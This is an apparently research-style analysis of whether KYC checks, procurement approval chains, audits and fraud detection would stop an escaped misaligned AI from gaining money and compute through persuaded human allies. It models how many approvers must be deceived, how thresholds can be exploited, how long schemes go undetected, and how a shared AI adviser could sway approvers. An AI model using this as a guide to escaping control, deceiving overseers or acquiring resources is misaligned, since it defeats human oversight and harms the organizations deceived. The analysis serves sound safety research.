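GAO's *DOD Excess Property* (2017) concerns a program through which the Defense Department gives surplus equipment to police forces and other law enforcement agencies. Investigators invented a federal agency, got it accepted into the program and obtained more than 100 controlled items worth about $1.2 million, including night-vision goggles, simulated rifles and simulated pipe bombs. Officials had approved the application without confirming that the agency existed, and warehouse staff did not routinely ask for identification from people collecting the goods.

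The military agency that runs the program told Federal News Network (*Pentagon fixing problems that let fake federal agency get $1.2 million*) that it would have required additional steps for working firearms or aircraft. This fits the earlier finding that organizations should keep their strictest approvals for the largest risks. Zina Merritt, GAO's director of defense capabilities and management, said that someone could have turned the equipment into lethal weapons. Nobody tested the stricter procedure, so the investigation is evidence only about a middle tier of goods.

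The agency corrected the problem quickly, training its warehouse staff and rewriting its procedures by November 2017. Every participating federal agency now had to sign an agreement and have a senior executive appoint a coordinator in writing. The military agency's inspector general then tested the new system seven times between December 2017 and March 2018 and judged the corrections effective. GAO lists all four of its recommendations as implemented.

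GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) described how investigators used shell companies and false licences to buy radioactive material from two American vendors. A dirty bomb uses conventional explosives to scatter such material, and even a small amount could be enough to make one. The vendors were supposed to sell only to licensed buyers, but the system for verifying licences did not detect the false ones. GAO asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which issues the licences, to make them harder to forge and to require vendors to verify more of them.

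This time the correction stalled. The commission's chair wrote to GAO in January 2023 about its planned response. In 2024, a second GAO report titled *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* found that the commission had not implemented 11 of the 18 recommendations GAO had made to it since 2012. Nearly all work on them had stopped by June 2024, the report found, after the commissioners voted against proceeding with a draft rule. GAO then asked Congress to consider ordering stronger verification itself.

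Two successful purchases and one successful application are too few to show how often such checks fail, and GAO's investigators are probably better at this than most impostors. But they had only ordinary human powers of persuasion, and in both cases they obtained goods whose sellers had far more reason to be careful than companies that rent out computers.

### Renting computing power

An AI that has copied itself out of its developer's control needs machines to run on. It could rent them from a *cloud provider*, a company that rents out computers in its data centres over the internet. Banks have a duty to check their customers, and cloud providers have none as old or as demanding.

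In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed a US government scheme in which providers would keep records on customers who use more than a certain amount of computing power and report the high-risk ones. They argued that the computing power needed to train and run advanced AI gives governments a practical point of control. The government would adjust the threshold over time to cover developers of the most advanced models without burdening everyone else, and would seek similar rules abroad.

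The threshold makes sense for Egan and Heim's main purpose, which is to oversee the companies that build the most capable models, but it suits the takeover scenario less well. Training a leading model takes enormous computing power, but running a copy of a finished one takes far less, so the government might never notice a customer who only ran a copy. An AI would exceed the threshold if it trained a successor or ran a very large number of copies, which are also the uses most likely to make it decisively powerful.

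On 29 January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a narrower duty. American cloud providers and their foreign resellers would have to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers trained large AI models, according to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024). The department could also restrict customers from particular countries. Each provider would need a written identification program adjusted to its own risks, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services*.

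The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security presented the proposal as a defence against foreign hackers. Providers would have had to ask every customer for enough information to identify the foreign ones, but an American with an American address who was helping an AI would have faced few further requirements. Since an AI can choose whom to persuade, a check focused on foreigners would mostly affect which people it sought as allies.

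A proposed rule isn't binding until the department issues a final version. Nixon Peabody (2024) traces the proposal mainly to two presidential orders. Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed in January 2021, called for the identity checks. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 added the reports on AI training, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. The 2024 proposal therefore shouldn't count as existing protection in the objection from organizations.

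American providers must obey export controls and trade sanctions, so they have reason to screen for forbidden customers. Because they also want to be paid, large providers have generally asked new customers for a payment card and limited how many AI chips a new account can rent before it requests more. These precautions catch some fraud, but a provider that accepts a card is partly relying on the bank that issued it. If the bank misjudged the customer, the provider will probably repeat the mistake, so the two checks protect less than two independent ones would.

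A request for thousands of chips is different because the chips are scarce and expensive. The provider will usually want a contract and evidence that the customer can pay, and its sales staff will want to know something about the project. That gives several people a chance to ask why an unknown company needs so many chips, although the prospect of a large commission may discourage sales staff from asking.

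### Monitoring over months

All these tests stopped early. The shell company researchers ended the correspondence once they knew what identification a firm required, and GAO's investigators never had to run a business with what they obtained. An AI seeking decisive power would need to keep its accounts open for months or years while moving larger and larger sums through them, and each payment would give someone another chance to notice.

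A check that looks almost worthless when tested on one transaction could be quite strong over a year. Suppose an AI's ally makes 200 large payments in that time, and each has a 2 percent chance of leading to an inquiry that exposes her. She has a 98 percent chance of making one payment without being exposed, but less than a 2 percent chance of making all 200. Even if the risk per payment is only half a percent, her chance of making all 200 without being exposed is about 37 percent.

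That calculation treats each payment as an independent chance to catch her, which overstates the bank's odds. Monitoring software looks for departures from a customer's normal pattern, and after 50 similar payments, another one fits the pattern. An analyst who accepted her explanation in March will probably accept it again in June. If there is a 30 percent chance that the bank decides early on that the business is genuine and never seriously reviews it again, she has at least a 30 percent chance of escaping detection, however many payments she makes.

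The accountant would not have the authority over her bank's staff that Heartland's chief executive had over his. But her payments would look less odd than his did, because they could stay within the rules and go to a company that sells servers.

Cloud providers can also monitor their customers. They can see how many chips a customer uses, for how long, and whether it pays its bills. They usually know much less about what the chips are doing, because most customers would not run their business on machines whose owner reads everything. A provider could therefore notice that a small consulting firm had started using as much computing power as an AI laboratory, but it would probably have to ask the firm why.

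## Procurement rules and the count for money, compute and hardware

For an AI's ally inside an established company, her employer's *procurement* rules are a bigger obstacle than sellers are. These rules govern how an organization decides to buy something, chooses a supplier and pays. They largely determine how many colleagues must agree before she can spend company money on computing power or hardware.

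### From request to payment

Suppose an engineer wants her company to buy servers. She files a request that describes the machines, their cost and the reason for buying them. The budget holder, usually the head of her department, must approve the spending. If the cost is above the *approval limit* for his post, someone more senior must approve it too. A buyer then collects competing bids or records why only one supplier will do. A lawyer reads the contract, and a security specialist checks whether the purchase could expose the company's data. The buyer then sends the supplier a purchase order, which commits the company to pay. Receipt, invoice matching and payment follow, as with the cooling equipment in the section on dual authorization.

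Only the budget holder and the executives above them should be judging whether the company needs the servers, so a process that involves ten people may contain just two or three decisions about the purpose of the purchase.

Some organizations also separate the power to sign from the power to decide. At Eastern Michigan University, administrators may sign contracts for up to $25,000 and senior administrators for up to $50,000, but they must get permission for the transaction itself from the appropriate authority. An AI that convinced one of these signatories would still need to convince whoever can permit the purchase, unless the same person holds both powers.

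### Approval limits at public and private universities

Companies rarely publish their approval limits, but many universities do. The University of North Texas System's *Delegation of Authority for Contracts and Agreements*, which its board re-approved in February 2026, requires board approval for any contract worth more than $5 million in the current fiscal year. The board must also approve multi-year contracts above $2 million a year, and contracts that run for more than five years and cost more than $10 million in total.

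Below those sums, the chancellor, the deputy chancellor or the president of the university concerned can approve a contract. They can delegate this power in writing, with a copy to the lawyers. The general counsel's office must approve the form of every contract unless it has granted an exemption, such as for standard-form contracts worth less than $1 million. A $4 million contract could therefore go ahead with one senior approval and a legal review.

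The exceptions can matter as much as the limits. The board doesn't vote on routinely purchased supplies or on purchases through state group-buying contracts, whatever they cost. It also doesn't vote again when an amendment raises the value of a contract it has approved by 25 percent or less, so a $20 million contract could grow by $5 million without another vote. If the board's chair, after consulting the chancellor, decides that a contract can't wait for the next meeting, the chancellor can approve it without the usual board vote, and the other members hear about it afterwards.

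At the University of North Texas System, a contract that nobody approved under these rules is void. This protects the university if it discovers the problem before paying, and may help it recover money or machines later. It is less useful for rented computing power, because the university can't take back a calculation that an AI has already run.

Other universities' rules include limits for lower-ranking staff. At UConn, academic directors can sign contracts below $50,000, an associate vice president those below $500,000, and the chief financial officer those of any amount, though contracts of $1 million or more may need the trustees' approval first. SIU System's *Procurement Authority Delegation* (2025) limits purchasing staff to contracts of up to $100,000 unless the president raises an individual's limit. Florida Tech's *Approval Matrix* (2020) has five bands, and the highest starts at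 $1 million.

Small organizations tend to require senior executives to approve even modest purchases. Under Elizabethtown College's *Contracting and Purchasing Authority Policy*, the controller can approve up to $25,000, while the president and the vice president for finance can each approve any amount. An academic director at UConn could sign for a $30,000 purchase, but at Elizabethtown it would go to the president or the vice president for finance. An AI would have fewer people to get past at the small college, but they are more senior and see a larger share of what the college buys.

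### Purchases by the US government

The US federal government also relaxes its rules for small purchases. Since 1 October 2025, its *micro-purchase threshold* has been $15,000 and its *simplified acquisition threshold* $350,000, according to the official *Table of effective dates for MPT and SAT*. A rule in the Federal Register (2025) raised the first from $10,000. In emergencies such as the response to a cyberattack, the thresholds rise to $25,000 and $1 million for purchases inside the United States.

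Below the micro-purchase threshold, an employee with a government purchase card can often buy something the same day. According to the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for other agencies, this takes work away from contracting officers, who have formal authority to sign contracts. Employees make millions of these purchases a year. Between the micro-purchase threshold and the higher simplified acquisition threshold, agencies face looser competition rules and less paperwork than for large contracts.

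In a 2026 legislative proposal, GSA recommends raising the limits much further, lifting the micro-purchase threshold in stages to $100,000 and the simplified acquisition threshold for commercial products and services to $10 million. Congress did not enact a similar proposal in 2025. GSA argues that the change would let contracting officers concentrate on the less than 1 percent of contract actions that account for more than 80 percent of spending. That is a sensible use of their time, since Sah and Stiglitz give reasons to reserve strict approvals for decisions where mistakes are costly. But higher limits would also reduce the number of people needed to commit sums that could rent a useful amount of computing power.

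Congress now lets less senior officials approve some large defence purchases. Before December 2025, a $60 million contract without full competition needed approval from the head of the contracting activity, the organization making the purchase. A competition advocate, a less senior official whose job is to promote competitive bidding, can now approve such contracts up to $100 million, according to McCarter & English's *FY2026 NDAA*. The most senior procurement official's approval is needed only above $500 million, up from $75 million. The number of required consents may not have changed, but an AI could now get a larger contract by misleading a more junior person. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) reports that the House's version of the next defence bill would adjust acquisition thresholds again.

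### Contracts that cluster just under a threshold

Thresholds also give people a reason to keep purchases below them. In *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, Palguta and Pertold (2017) examined a Czech reform that created several new thresholds. Until July 2006, public bodies had to award contracts through auctions open to any company. Afterwards, they could choose which companies to invite, as long as they invited at least five and expected the contract to cost less than the threshold, which for construction was 20 million Czech crowns (about $1 million).

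An earlier version of the study, Palguta (2016), covers more than 45,000 contracts worth about $52 billion. After the reform, the number of contracts with expected values up to 250,000 crowns below the threshold rose by 156 percent for construction, 113 percent for goods and 182 percent for services. If officials had ignored the thresholds, the distribution of expected values should have changed little. The cluster of construction contracts also stayed at the legal limit between 2007 and 2010 while building costs changed, so officials were probably responding to the rule rather than to demand for projects of that size.

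Palguta roughly estimates that someone had adjusted the value of about 11 percent of the contracts that went through the easier procedure. This was possible because engineers at each public body estimated the value beforehand, using standard costs that nobody strictly enforced, and the winning bid could exceed the estimate. The people requesting a purchase therefore had some influence over which rules applied to it. They would have less influence where the limit applies to the signed contract price, as at North Texas.

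Goods clustered the least, perhaps because their prices are easier to check. Palguta cites computer hardware as something with readily available comparison prices, and consulting as something harder to price. An engineer would probably find it hard to misstate the cost of a rack of servers, but easier to misstate how much cloud computing a project will use.

After the reform, construction contracts just below the threshold were about three times as likely to go to companies with anonymous owners, whom the customer checks described in the previous section are supposed to identify. Relative to official estimates, these companies' contract prices were also about 9 percentage points higher than those of similar contracts with traceable owners. This looks like corruption, but Palguta had no data on the quality of the work and couldn't tell how much the public lost. Some officials may have wanted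 only to save time or hire a builder they trusted. A VoxEU column suggests that getting round strict rules in Italy might improve the quality of procurement as well as allow more abuse, and cites studies of clustering in Hungary and the United States.

The clustering shows that thresholds affect behaviour, since officials would have no reason to adjust a contract's value to avoid a rule that everyone ignored. It also shows that many officials avoid a demanding process when an easier one is available, even without an AI urging them to. However, the Czech officials were avoiding open competition rather than a second signature, so the figures don't measure how often people avoid their own approvers.

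### A construction: one engineer and $4 million

The following case is hypothetical. It combines the steps and schedules above with invented approval limits, and its headcounts are estimates.

A company that makes software for factories has 600 employees and annual revenue of $150 million. Department heads can approve purchases up to $100,000, the finance chief up to $1 million and the chief executive up to $5 million. Anything larger goes to a board of seven directors. Each rank must approve a request before it reaches the next.

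An AI has convinced one engineer, who has no special rank and cannot approve spending herself. It wants her to obtain a $4 million payment to an outside company, a year of computing power rented for the same amount, or a $4 million order of *AI accelerators*, the specialized chips that train and run AI models. The tables separate the people she must deceive about why the money is being spent from those who only need to think their part of the paperwork looks ordinary.

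The payment goes to a new supplier for engineering work that the company doesn't need.

| Step and role | People | What it takes | Record left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer requests the work | 1 | Convinced | Request in her name |
| Manager and department head approve the budget | 2 | Deceived | Approvals, budget code |
| Finance chief and chief executive approve the sum | 2 | Deceived | Signatures |
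| Buyer and lawyer review the supplier and contract | 2 | Find it ordinary | Bids, contract drafts |
| Colleague confirms the work is complete | 1 | Deceived | Signed receipt |
| Records clerk and accounts clerk process the supplier and invoice | 2 | Find it ordinary | Supplier file, matched invoice |
| Two treasury officers release the money | 2 | Find it ordinary | Bank log |

The total is 12 people, and she must deceive five of them. A reasonable range for a medium-sized company is 7 to 16. The count falls to 7 if the supplier is already on file with a standard contract, the finance chief can approve $4 million, the engineer reports directly to the department head, and she can confirm the work herself. Adding four directors, a majority of the board, raises the total to 16.

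The department head has the hardest role. He can approve only a fortieth of the sum, so he has to adopt a junior engineer's idea as his own and defend it to the finance chief. He will probably ask the engineer questions that a clerk never would.

A contract to rent computing power needs slightly more people, but she has to deceive fewer of them.

| Step and role | People | What it takes | Record left |
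|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer requests the computing power | 1 | Convinced | Written business case |
| Manager and department head approve the budget | 2 | Deceived | Approvals, budget code |
| Finance chief and chief executive approve the sum | 2 | Deceived | Signatures |
| Buyer, lawyer and security specialist review the contract | 3 | Find it ordinary | Bids, contract drafts, security review |
| Provider's account manager and credit reviewer accept the order | 2 | Find it ordinary | Customer file |
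| Accounts clerk and two treasury officers pay the bills | 3 | Find it ordinary | Invoices, bank log |

That makes 13 people, within a range of about 6 to 17, and the engineer has to deceive four of them. The low figure applies if the company already rents from this provider under a contract that lets it rent more. The computing power is real and the invoices are accurate, so nobody has to confirm work that the company didn't need. The engineer misleads her superiors only about what she will use the computing power for, which would be hard for them to check afterwards if they don't understand her work.

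Hardware has to arrive somewhere, and that brings in more people.

| Step and role | People | What it takes | Record left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer requests the accelerators | 1 | Convinced | Written business case |
| Manager and department head approve the budget | 2 | Deceived | Approvals, budget code |
| Finance chief and chief executive approve the sum | 2 | Deceived | Signatures |
| Buyer, lawyer and security specialist review the order | 3 | Find it ordinary | Bids, contract, security review |
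| Facilities manager and data-centre operator provide space and power | 2 | Find it ordinary | Floor plan, power agreement |
| Seller's account manager and export-compliance officer accept the order | 2 | Find it ordinary | Customer file, export check |
| Warehouse worker and installer receive the machines | 2 | Find it ordinary | Delivery note, serial numbers |
| Accounts clerk and two treasury officers pay | 3 | Find it ordinary | Invoice, bank log |

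Here the total is 17, with four people to deceive and a range of about 9 to 24. The low figure applies to a company that regularly buys such machines and has room for them. At the high end, the order also needs four directors, a landlord, a planner at the electricity company and a government official who grants an export licence.

Several of these people work outside the company, so its chief executive can't give them orders. Delivery also takes time. Trustees at the University of Florida approved $24 million for a new version of its supercomputer, which the chipmaker NVIDIA expected to deliver in the first half of the following year. The Texas A&M University System's announcement, *Texas A&M System Triples Supercomputing Capacity*, describes a $45 million purchase of NVIDIA machines through a reseller, which adds another company to the transaction. Texas Tech needs the consent of state lawmakers,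 whom it is asking for $71 million, including $35 million for computing infrastructure, according to Treon in *Texas Tech Seeks $71M for Advanced Computing Expansion*.

These are public universities, where large purchases get more scrutiny than they would at a private company. Even a purchase of ordinary office computers can go to a public board for approval, as Northern Star's *Board of Trustees approves $1.7 million computer upgrade project* reports about Northern Illinois University.

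### What changes the totals

The engineer's chance of success depends more on how many people she must deceive than on how many are involved in total. Suppose each person she must deceive believes her half the time, each of the others approves 95 percent of the time, and they all decide independently. Her chance of success is about 2.3 percent for the payment, 4.1 percent for the computing contract and 3.4 percent for the accelerators. Buying the accelerators requires four more people than renting computing power, but those four rarely refuse, so they lower her chance only slightly.

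If only her manager really judges the request, and each later approver accepts 95 percent of what he has approved, her chances rise to about 30, 28 and 23 percent. A finance chief who assumes the department head has checked the business case provides little more protection than a clerk.

The ally's rank also makes a large difference. At Upper Iowa University, the number of signatures depends on both the amount and the requester's rank. If the AI convinced the constructed company's finance chief instead of the engineer, the payment would need nine people rather than 12, and she would have to deceive only the chief executive and the colleague who confirms the work. Under the first set of assumptions, her chance of success would be about 18 percent, eight times the engineer's. It would probably be higher in practice, because the treasury officers and clerks work for her.

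Small purchases can bypass almost everyone who would have to approve a larger one. An engineer with a company card or an existing cloud account can often rent a few machines without asking anybody, so the AI needs only her consent. At an illustrative price of $3 an hour per accelerator, the current federal micro-purchase threshold of $15,000 would cover eight accelerators for about 26 days. For many finished AI models, that could be enough to run a copy. Accounts staff might question the bill at the end of the month, but the AI would already have used the machines.

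Routine purchases are also easier to get approved. Managers at a factory-software company that has never trained an AI model will want to know why it suddenly needs $4 million of accelerators. A company whose business is training models might order that much every week, and its executives may never see an individual order. Its engineers may also have access to many accelerators the company already owns. An ally there could give an AI time on them without buying anything, so procurement rules would not stop her.

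Company size has a less predictable effect. A larger company has more specialized reviewers and usually requires more signatures for the same type of purchase, but its approval limits are also higher, so the chief executive may never see a $4 million request. At a very small company, the owner and a bookkeeper might handle every step, though the owner would surely notice a $4 million payment.

At the same $3 an hour, even a successful $4 million request would rent only about 150 accelerators for a year, a small fraction of what AI companies use to train their leading models. If the engineer asked for a hundred times as much, the contract would cost more than twice her company's yearly revenue, and the board, the bank and the cloud provider would all want to know how the company planned to pay. The AI could instead try to get $4 million from each of a hundred similar companies, but it would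 need a convinced engineer at every one, and together those engineers would have to deceive about 400 managers and executives.

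## Audits, tips and the time before discovery

If the engineer in the previous section gets her $4 million contract approved, the approvals, invoices and payments stay in her company's records, and someone who examines them later may work out what she did. An *audit* is a later examination of records by someone who did not take part in the actions being examined. In an *internal audit*, the organization's own reviewers, or consultants it hires, check its records and controls. The IIA, the professional body for internal auditors, expects this work to be independent and objective. In an *external audit*, an outside firm examines the organization's annual financial statements.

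*Reconciliations* and *whistleblowing* also often reveal the same problems. In a reconciliation, staff compare records that should agree, such as the company's ledger and its bank statement. Whistleblowing means reporting suspected wrongdoing to someone who may be able to act on it, such as a manager, a hotline or the police.

These checks rarely block an act, because they usually happen after the money is gone. Accountants call a control *preventive* if it can stop an act and *detective* if it reveals the act afterwards. GAO's *Federal Internal Control Standards* treat detective controls partly as a fallback that agencies can strengthen when preventive ones aren't feasible.

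Discovery can still limit how long a scheme runs, and the risk of it may deter people from starting one, but only if they know they are doing something wrong. The managers and executives whom the engineer deceives think they are approving a normal contract, so the risk doesn't deter them. The engineer has reason to fear an audit, though she may accept the risk for a cause she believes in. The AI can't lose a job or go to prison, but it may expect its developer to retrain it or shut it down if an investigation leads back to it.

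### What an external auditor looks for

Under IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), which applies to financial periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, an organization's management and board have the main responsibility for preventing and detecting fraud. The external auditor seeks *reasonable assurance*, a high but not absolute level of confidence, that fraud has not caused a material misstatement in the financial statements. A misstatement is material if it could affect the decisions of people who rely on the statements. The amounts employees steal are often too small to be material.

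The engineer's computing contract might pass an external audit even though it is large, because an auditor would not need to know what the machines were doing to confirm that the accounts record its cost accurately. An internal auditor is more likely to ask whether the company needed the machines, but would have to understand the engineer's work to judge her answer.

The $4 million payment for unnecessary engineering work is easier to catch, because an auditor can ask to see the work. But if the engineer has also persuaded the colleague who confirmed that the work was complete, the auditor will find a signed receipt and hear the same story from two people. The IAASB warns that collusion can make false evidence look persuasive, and that auditors are more likely to miss fraud by managers, who can often alter records or override controls.

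### How organizations discover fraud

The best recent figures on fraud discovery come from *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators. It covers 2,402 cases in 143 countries and territories in which people abused their jobs to enrich themselves at their employer's expense. The median loss was $104,000, and a typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it.

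| How the organization first discovered the fraud | Share of cases | Median duration |
|---|---|---|
| Tip | 43% | 12 months |
| Internal audit | 15% | 12 months |
| Management review | 13% | 12 months |
| Account reconciliation | 5% | 8 months |
| Automated monitoring of transactions or data | 3% | 7 months |
| External audit | 2% | 18 months |
| Notification by law enforcement | 2% | 24 months |

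External audits uncovered only 2 percent of the frauds, although 83 percent of the organizations had their financial statements audited. The survey may exaggerate the contrast with internal audit, because respondents probably reported more of the cases that their own profession had found. Internal auditors made up 22 percent of respondents and external auditors 2 percent.

Frauds lasted much longer when the perpetrator held a higher rank. The median was 8 months for ordinary employees, 14 for managers, and 23 for owners and executives. An AI that convinces a finance chief instead of an engineer therefore has fewer people to deceive and probably more time before the fraud is discovered.

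Employees supplied 55 percent of the tips, customers 21 percent and suppliers 11 percent, so roughly a quarter of all the cases came to light through an employee's tip. The earlier model of required consents depends on a different rate, the share of people who report a request after refusing it. ACFE cannot count the employees who noticed something and kept quiet.

Training employees to recognize fraud may not make them much more likely to report it. ACFE says trained employees were more than twice as likely to submit a tip, apparently because 71 percent of the employees who submitted one had been trained. But 67 percent of the organizations in the study trained their employees, so we would expect most of those who submitted tips to have been trained even if training made no difference. Together, the two percentages imply that trained employees were only about 1.2 times as likely as untrained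 ones to submit a tip.

Colleagues may also have less to notice if an AI's ally isn't stealing for herself. In 39 percent of the cases the fraudster was living beyond their means, and in 29 percent they had financial difficulties. An engineer who diverts computing power because she thinks an AI deserves more freedom has no reason to start spending more. She might still show less common warning signs, such as being unusually close to a supplier or unwilling to share her duties.

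Even suspicious colleagues may report their suspicions to the wrong person. Among whistleblowers who went to someone directly, 32 percent went to their own supervisor, the most common choice. If the AI has convinced that supervisor, the report may go no further, and the AI may learn of it.

### The frauds that nobody reported

ACFE accepted a case only if somebody had completed an investigation and identified the perpetrator with reasonable confidence. The study therefore omits undiscovered frauds, including any that ended years ago. The 12-month figure describes only discovered frauds, and the typical time for all frauds could be much longer. Organizations discovered 56 percent of the frauds in the study within a year. If half of all frauds are never discovered, organizations discover only 28 percent of the total within a year.

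The choice of cases has the opposite effect, because ACFE asked each investigator to describe the largest one they had handled since January 2024. Losses grow with time, so the largest cases tend to be long frauds rather than small ones that a colleague stopped in the first week. The typical detected fraud may therefore last less than 12 months. The survey can't show which effect is larger.

The study also covers only employees who deceived their employers. It would exclude the Arup and Pathé frauds, where outsiders deceived the employees who sent the money. Such frauds can come to light much sooner, because employees who realize they were deceived have no reason to hide what they did. The study's durations are therefore a better guide to how long an AI could go undetected with a willing ally than to how long it could if it had deceived everybody.

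### More accomplices and larger losses

Each additional person an AI's ally approaches could inform on her. But anyone who agrees to help can also disable a check that would have stopped her, by signing what they should have refused or confirming a delivery that never came. ACFE found that frauds with more perpetrators cost much more:

| Perpetrators | Share of cases | Median loss | Median duration |
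|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 | 12 months |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 | 12 months |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 | 12 months |

Groups of three or more took almost six times as much as people acting alone over the same amount of time. If extra accomplices mainly increased the risk of a leak, the larger groups should have been caught sooner. Perhaps they were better at hiding their frauds, which roughly cancelled out the added risk.

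However, the table includes only groups that succeeded in recruiting someone. If an accountant asks a colleague to help her steal and the colleague reports her the same afternoon, there may be no loss for an investigator to describe. Recruitment could be very risky even if these figures don't show it, so they don't contradict the earlier finding that reporting can greatly reduce an AI's chances.

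The difference in losses may have other causes. A large theft may need more people, in which case the size of the theft determines the size of the group. Asking investigators for their largest case probably produced more group frauds than a random sample would have. Only about half of the accomplices were fellow employees. Many of the rest were suppliers or customers, who can help with a fraud but have no part in the organization's approvals.

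An ordinary thief can choose accomplices from among friends and give up if nobody suitable is available. An AI that needs a particular treasury officer's consent has less choice, unless it can try another company.

### A single transfer and a continuing contract

Audits protect best against schemes that take longer to finish than auditors take to notice them. The two purchases from the constructed company each cost $4 million but differ greatly in this respect.

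Suppose the company sends the $4 million payment for engineering work on 3 March. The AI's ally controls the recipient and spends the money on rented computing power within a week. When accounts staff reconcile the bank statement with the ledger at the end of March, nobody objects, because the payment appears in both and has an approved invoice. An internal auditor might pick it for review in the summer, and the external auditors start work after the financial year ends. If someone discovers the fraud the following March, the AI will have had the money for a year.

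Even automated monitoring, which typically takes seven months to detect a fraud, would be far too slow in this example. Heartland's chief executive, by comparison, sent $47.1 million in less than six weeks. In ACFE's study, 56 percent of organizations recovered none of their losses to fraud, and only 15 percent recovered everything. Copying a model's weights is even harder to undo, because the AI needs to succeed only once and investigators may not find every copy.

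The computing contract gives the company many more chances to notice. At $4 million a year, the provider bills about $333,000 a month, which the department head sees in each monthly budget report. Colleagues may wonder why their own projects are short of machines. If the engineer wants a second year, she has to persuade her superiors again, and they will probably ask what the first year produced.

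The next table shows how many of the study's frauds were still running undetected after various periods, calculated by adding up its duration figures. It also shows how much computing power the AI would have received by each point if the company kept renewing the contract.

| Time since the start | Frauds still undetected | Computing power received |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 67% | $2 million |
| 1 year | 44% | $4 million |
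| 2 years | 22% | $8 million |
| 3 years | 13% | $12 million |
| 5 years | 5% | $20 million |

If its contract takes as long to discover as these frauds did, an AI that needs the machines for six months has about a two-thirds chance of finishing before anyone notices, and one that needs them for five years has about a one-in-twenty chance. The contract may be easier to notice than most of the frauds, which typically cost their victims about $9,400 a month. But the engineer's superiors approved it and its paperwork is accurate, so people may see the bills every month without suspecting anything.

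If the AI had allies obtain similar contracts at many companies, the first discovery would come sooner. Suppose each company has the same chance of discovering its contract every month, enough to give it an even chance of doing so within a year. With ten companies, the median time until the first discovery is about five weeks. With a hundred, it is less than four days, although in practice it would probably take longer because no company would have received a bill by then.

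The first discovery endangers the other contracts only if the company tells someone outside. Organizations referred 54 percent of the cases in ACFE's study to law enforcement, down from 69 percent in the 2008 edition. Among organizations that didn't refer cases, 51 percent considered internal discipline sufficient and 35 percent feared bad publicity. Mason Wilder, ACFE's research director, argues in Security Management's *New Report Highlights Limitations of Relying on Background Screening as Fraud Prevention* (2026) that unreported fraudsters can move on without a record and cause problems at another organization. An AI could benefit in the same way. A company that quietly dismissed the engineer for misusing its machines might never learn that an AI had suggested it, and the other nine companies would not be warned.

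### Faster detection with AI

AI tools might shorten the time before discovery. They could read every contract and compare its stated purpose with how the machines are actually used, whereas human auditors usually have time to check only a sample. The IAASB allows auditors to use automated tools to search large amounts of data for unusual patterns, as long as they still use their own judgment.

The evidence that AI tools would help organizations detect fraud is still indirect. In a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), organizations that proactively monitored and analysed their data detected frauds after a median of 9 months and had a median loss of $70,000, compared with 16 months and $150,000 at organizations that didn't. ACFE asked about data monitoring in general and did not test AI tools separately.

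The figures may also overstate the effect of monitoring, because careful organizations tend to adopt many controls together. All 18 controls in the study were associated with lower losses. Even organizations with employee support programs had a median loss 36 percent lower than those without, and it is hard to believe the programs alone caused that difference. Surprise audits were associated with a drop in the time before discovery from 16 months to 8, but other controls may explain some of that drop too.

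If monitoring really cut the delay from 16 months to 9, the company would discover the computing contract seven months earlier and deny the AI about $2.3 million of computing power. The money from the single transfer would still have left long before discovery. To stop that transfer, the software would have to flag it before the bank released the money, and the company would have to hold the payment until somebody had checked it. The software would then be a preventive control, much like an additional approver. But if it ran on the same AI model that had persuaded the engineer, it might approve the payment for the same reasons she requested it.

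## Whether the approvers judge independently

The third premise of the objection from organizations is that several people are much harder to sway than one. Probably the strongest reply is that this premise fails when all the approvers take advice from the same AI. An error in the advice can then reach them all, even if the company follows all its signature rules.

Suppose a finance chief and a chief executive must both sign a 60-page computing contract. Each reads it alone and has a 30 percent chance of missing a clause that commits the company for five years instead of one. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the clause 9 percent of the time. Now suppose each instead reads a one-page summary from the company's AI assistant, and the summary leaves the clause out. Because they rely on the same summary, their mistakes are no longer independent. Both sign, and so would a third person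 who read the same page.

The assistant might omit the clause by accident. In a takeover attempt, though, the same AI that persuaded an engineer to request a contract could also draft her business case, summarize it for her manager and answer the finance chief's questions about it. The computing contract in the section on procurement rules needed consent from 13 people, four of whom the engineer had to deceive. Those numbers would stay the same, but the four people's judgments about the contract's purpose might effectively be a single judgment because they all depended on the same AI.

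This requires the AI that persuades and the AI that advises to be the same system or to cooperate. A factory-software company may buy its assistant from a developer with no connection to the AI that persuaded its engineer. AI developers are more exposed, because their employees have an obvious reason to use the company's own model for everything, including decisions about who may copy its weights.

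### The argument that officials will trust a misaligned adviser

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a 2026 post on the web forum LessWrong, applies this problem to governments. It describes an imagined politician whose AI adviser falsely reports that a longtime human adviser is undermining him. The chief of staff has noticed the human adviser's absences, a think tank has criticized his record, and constituents are writing in to complain. These look like separate sources, but the AI wrote or influenced most of them. The last time the politician ignored the AI's advice, about an infrastructure bill, his state spent $40 million on emergency repairs.

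In outline, the argument has four premises:

1. Officials are adopting AI quickly, which gives it many chances to influence them.
2. The AI is nearly always right and useful, so officials have good reason to trust it, and those who don't will fall behind.
3. Their staff, colleagues and constituents use the same AI, so its claims seem to have independent support.
4. Anyone who wants to correct a false claim has to reach the officials through information that the AI selects and summarizes.

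The author concludes that a powerful misaligned AI could get most people to do something "slightly crazy", such as dismissing a loyal adviser, but couldn't convince them that 1 + 1 = 3.

The first premise has good support. In January 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the chatbot Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network. A commenter on the post mentions that British police banned an Israeli football team's fans from a match, partly because of an earlier visit by the team that an AI had invented. The AI's error was accidental, but the police would have caught it by checking a list of past fixtures.

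The second premise matters most for approvers. Someone who double-checks an adviser that is right 99 times in 100 will usually find she has wasted her time, and her employer may notice that she is slow. The premise is weaker for very large payments, where one error can cost more than years of checking. A company can easily identify those payments in advance, whereas a politician may not know which of the day's fifty claims to check.

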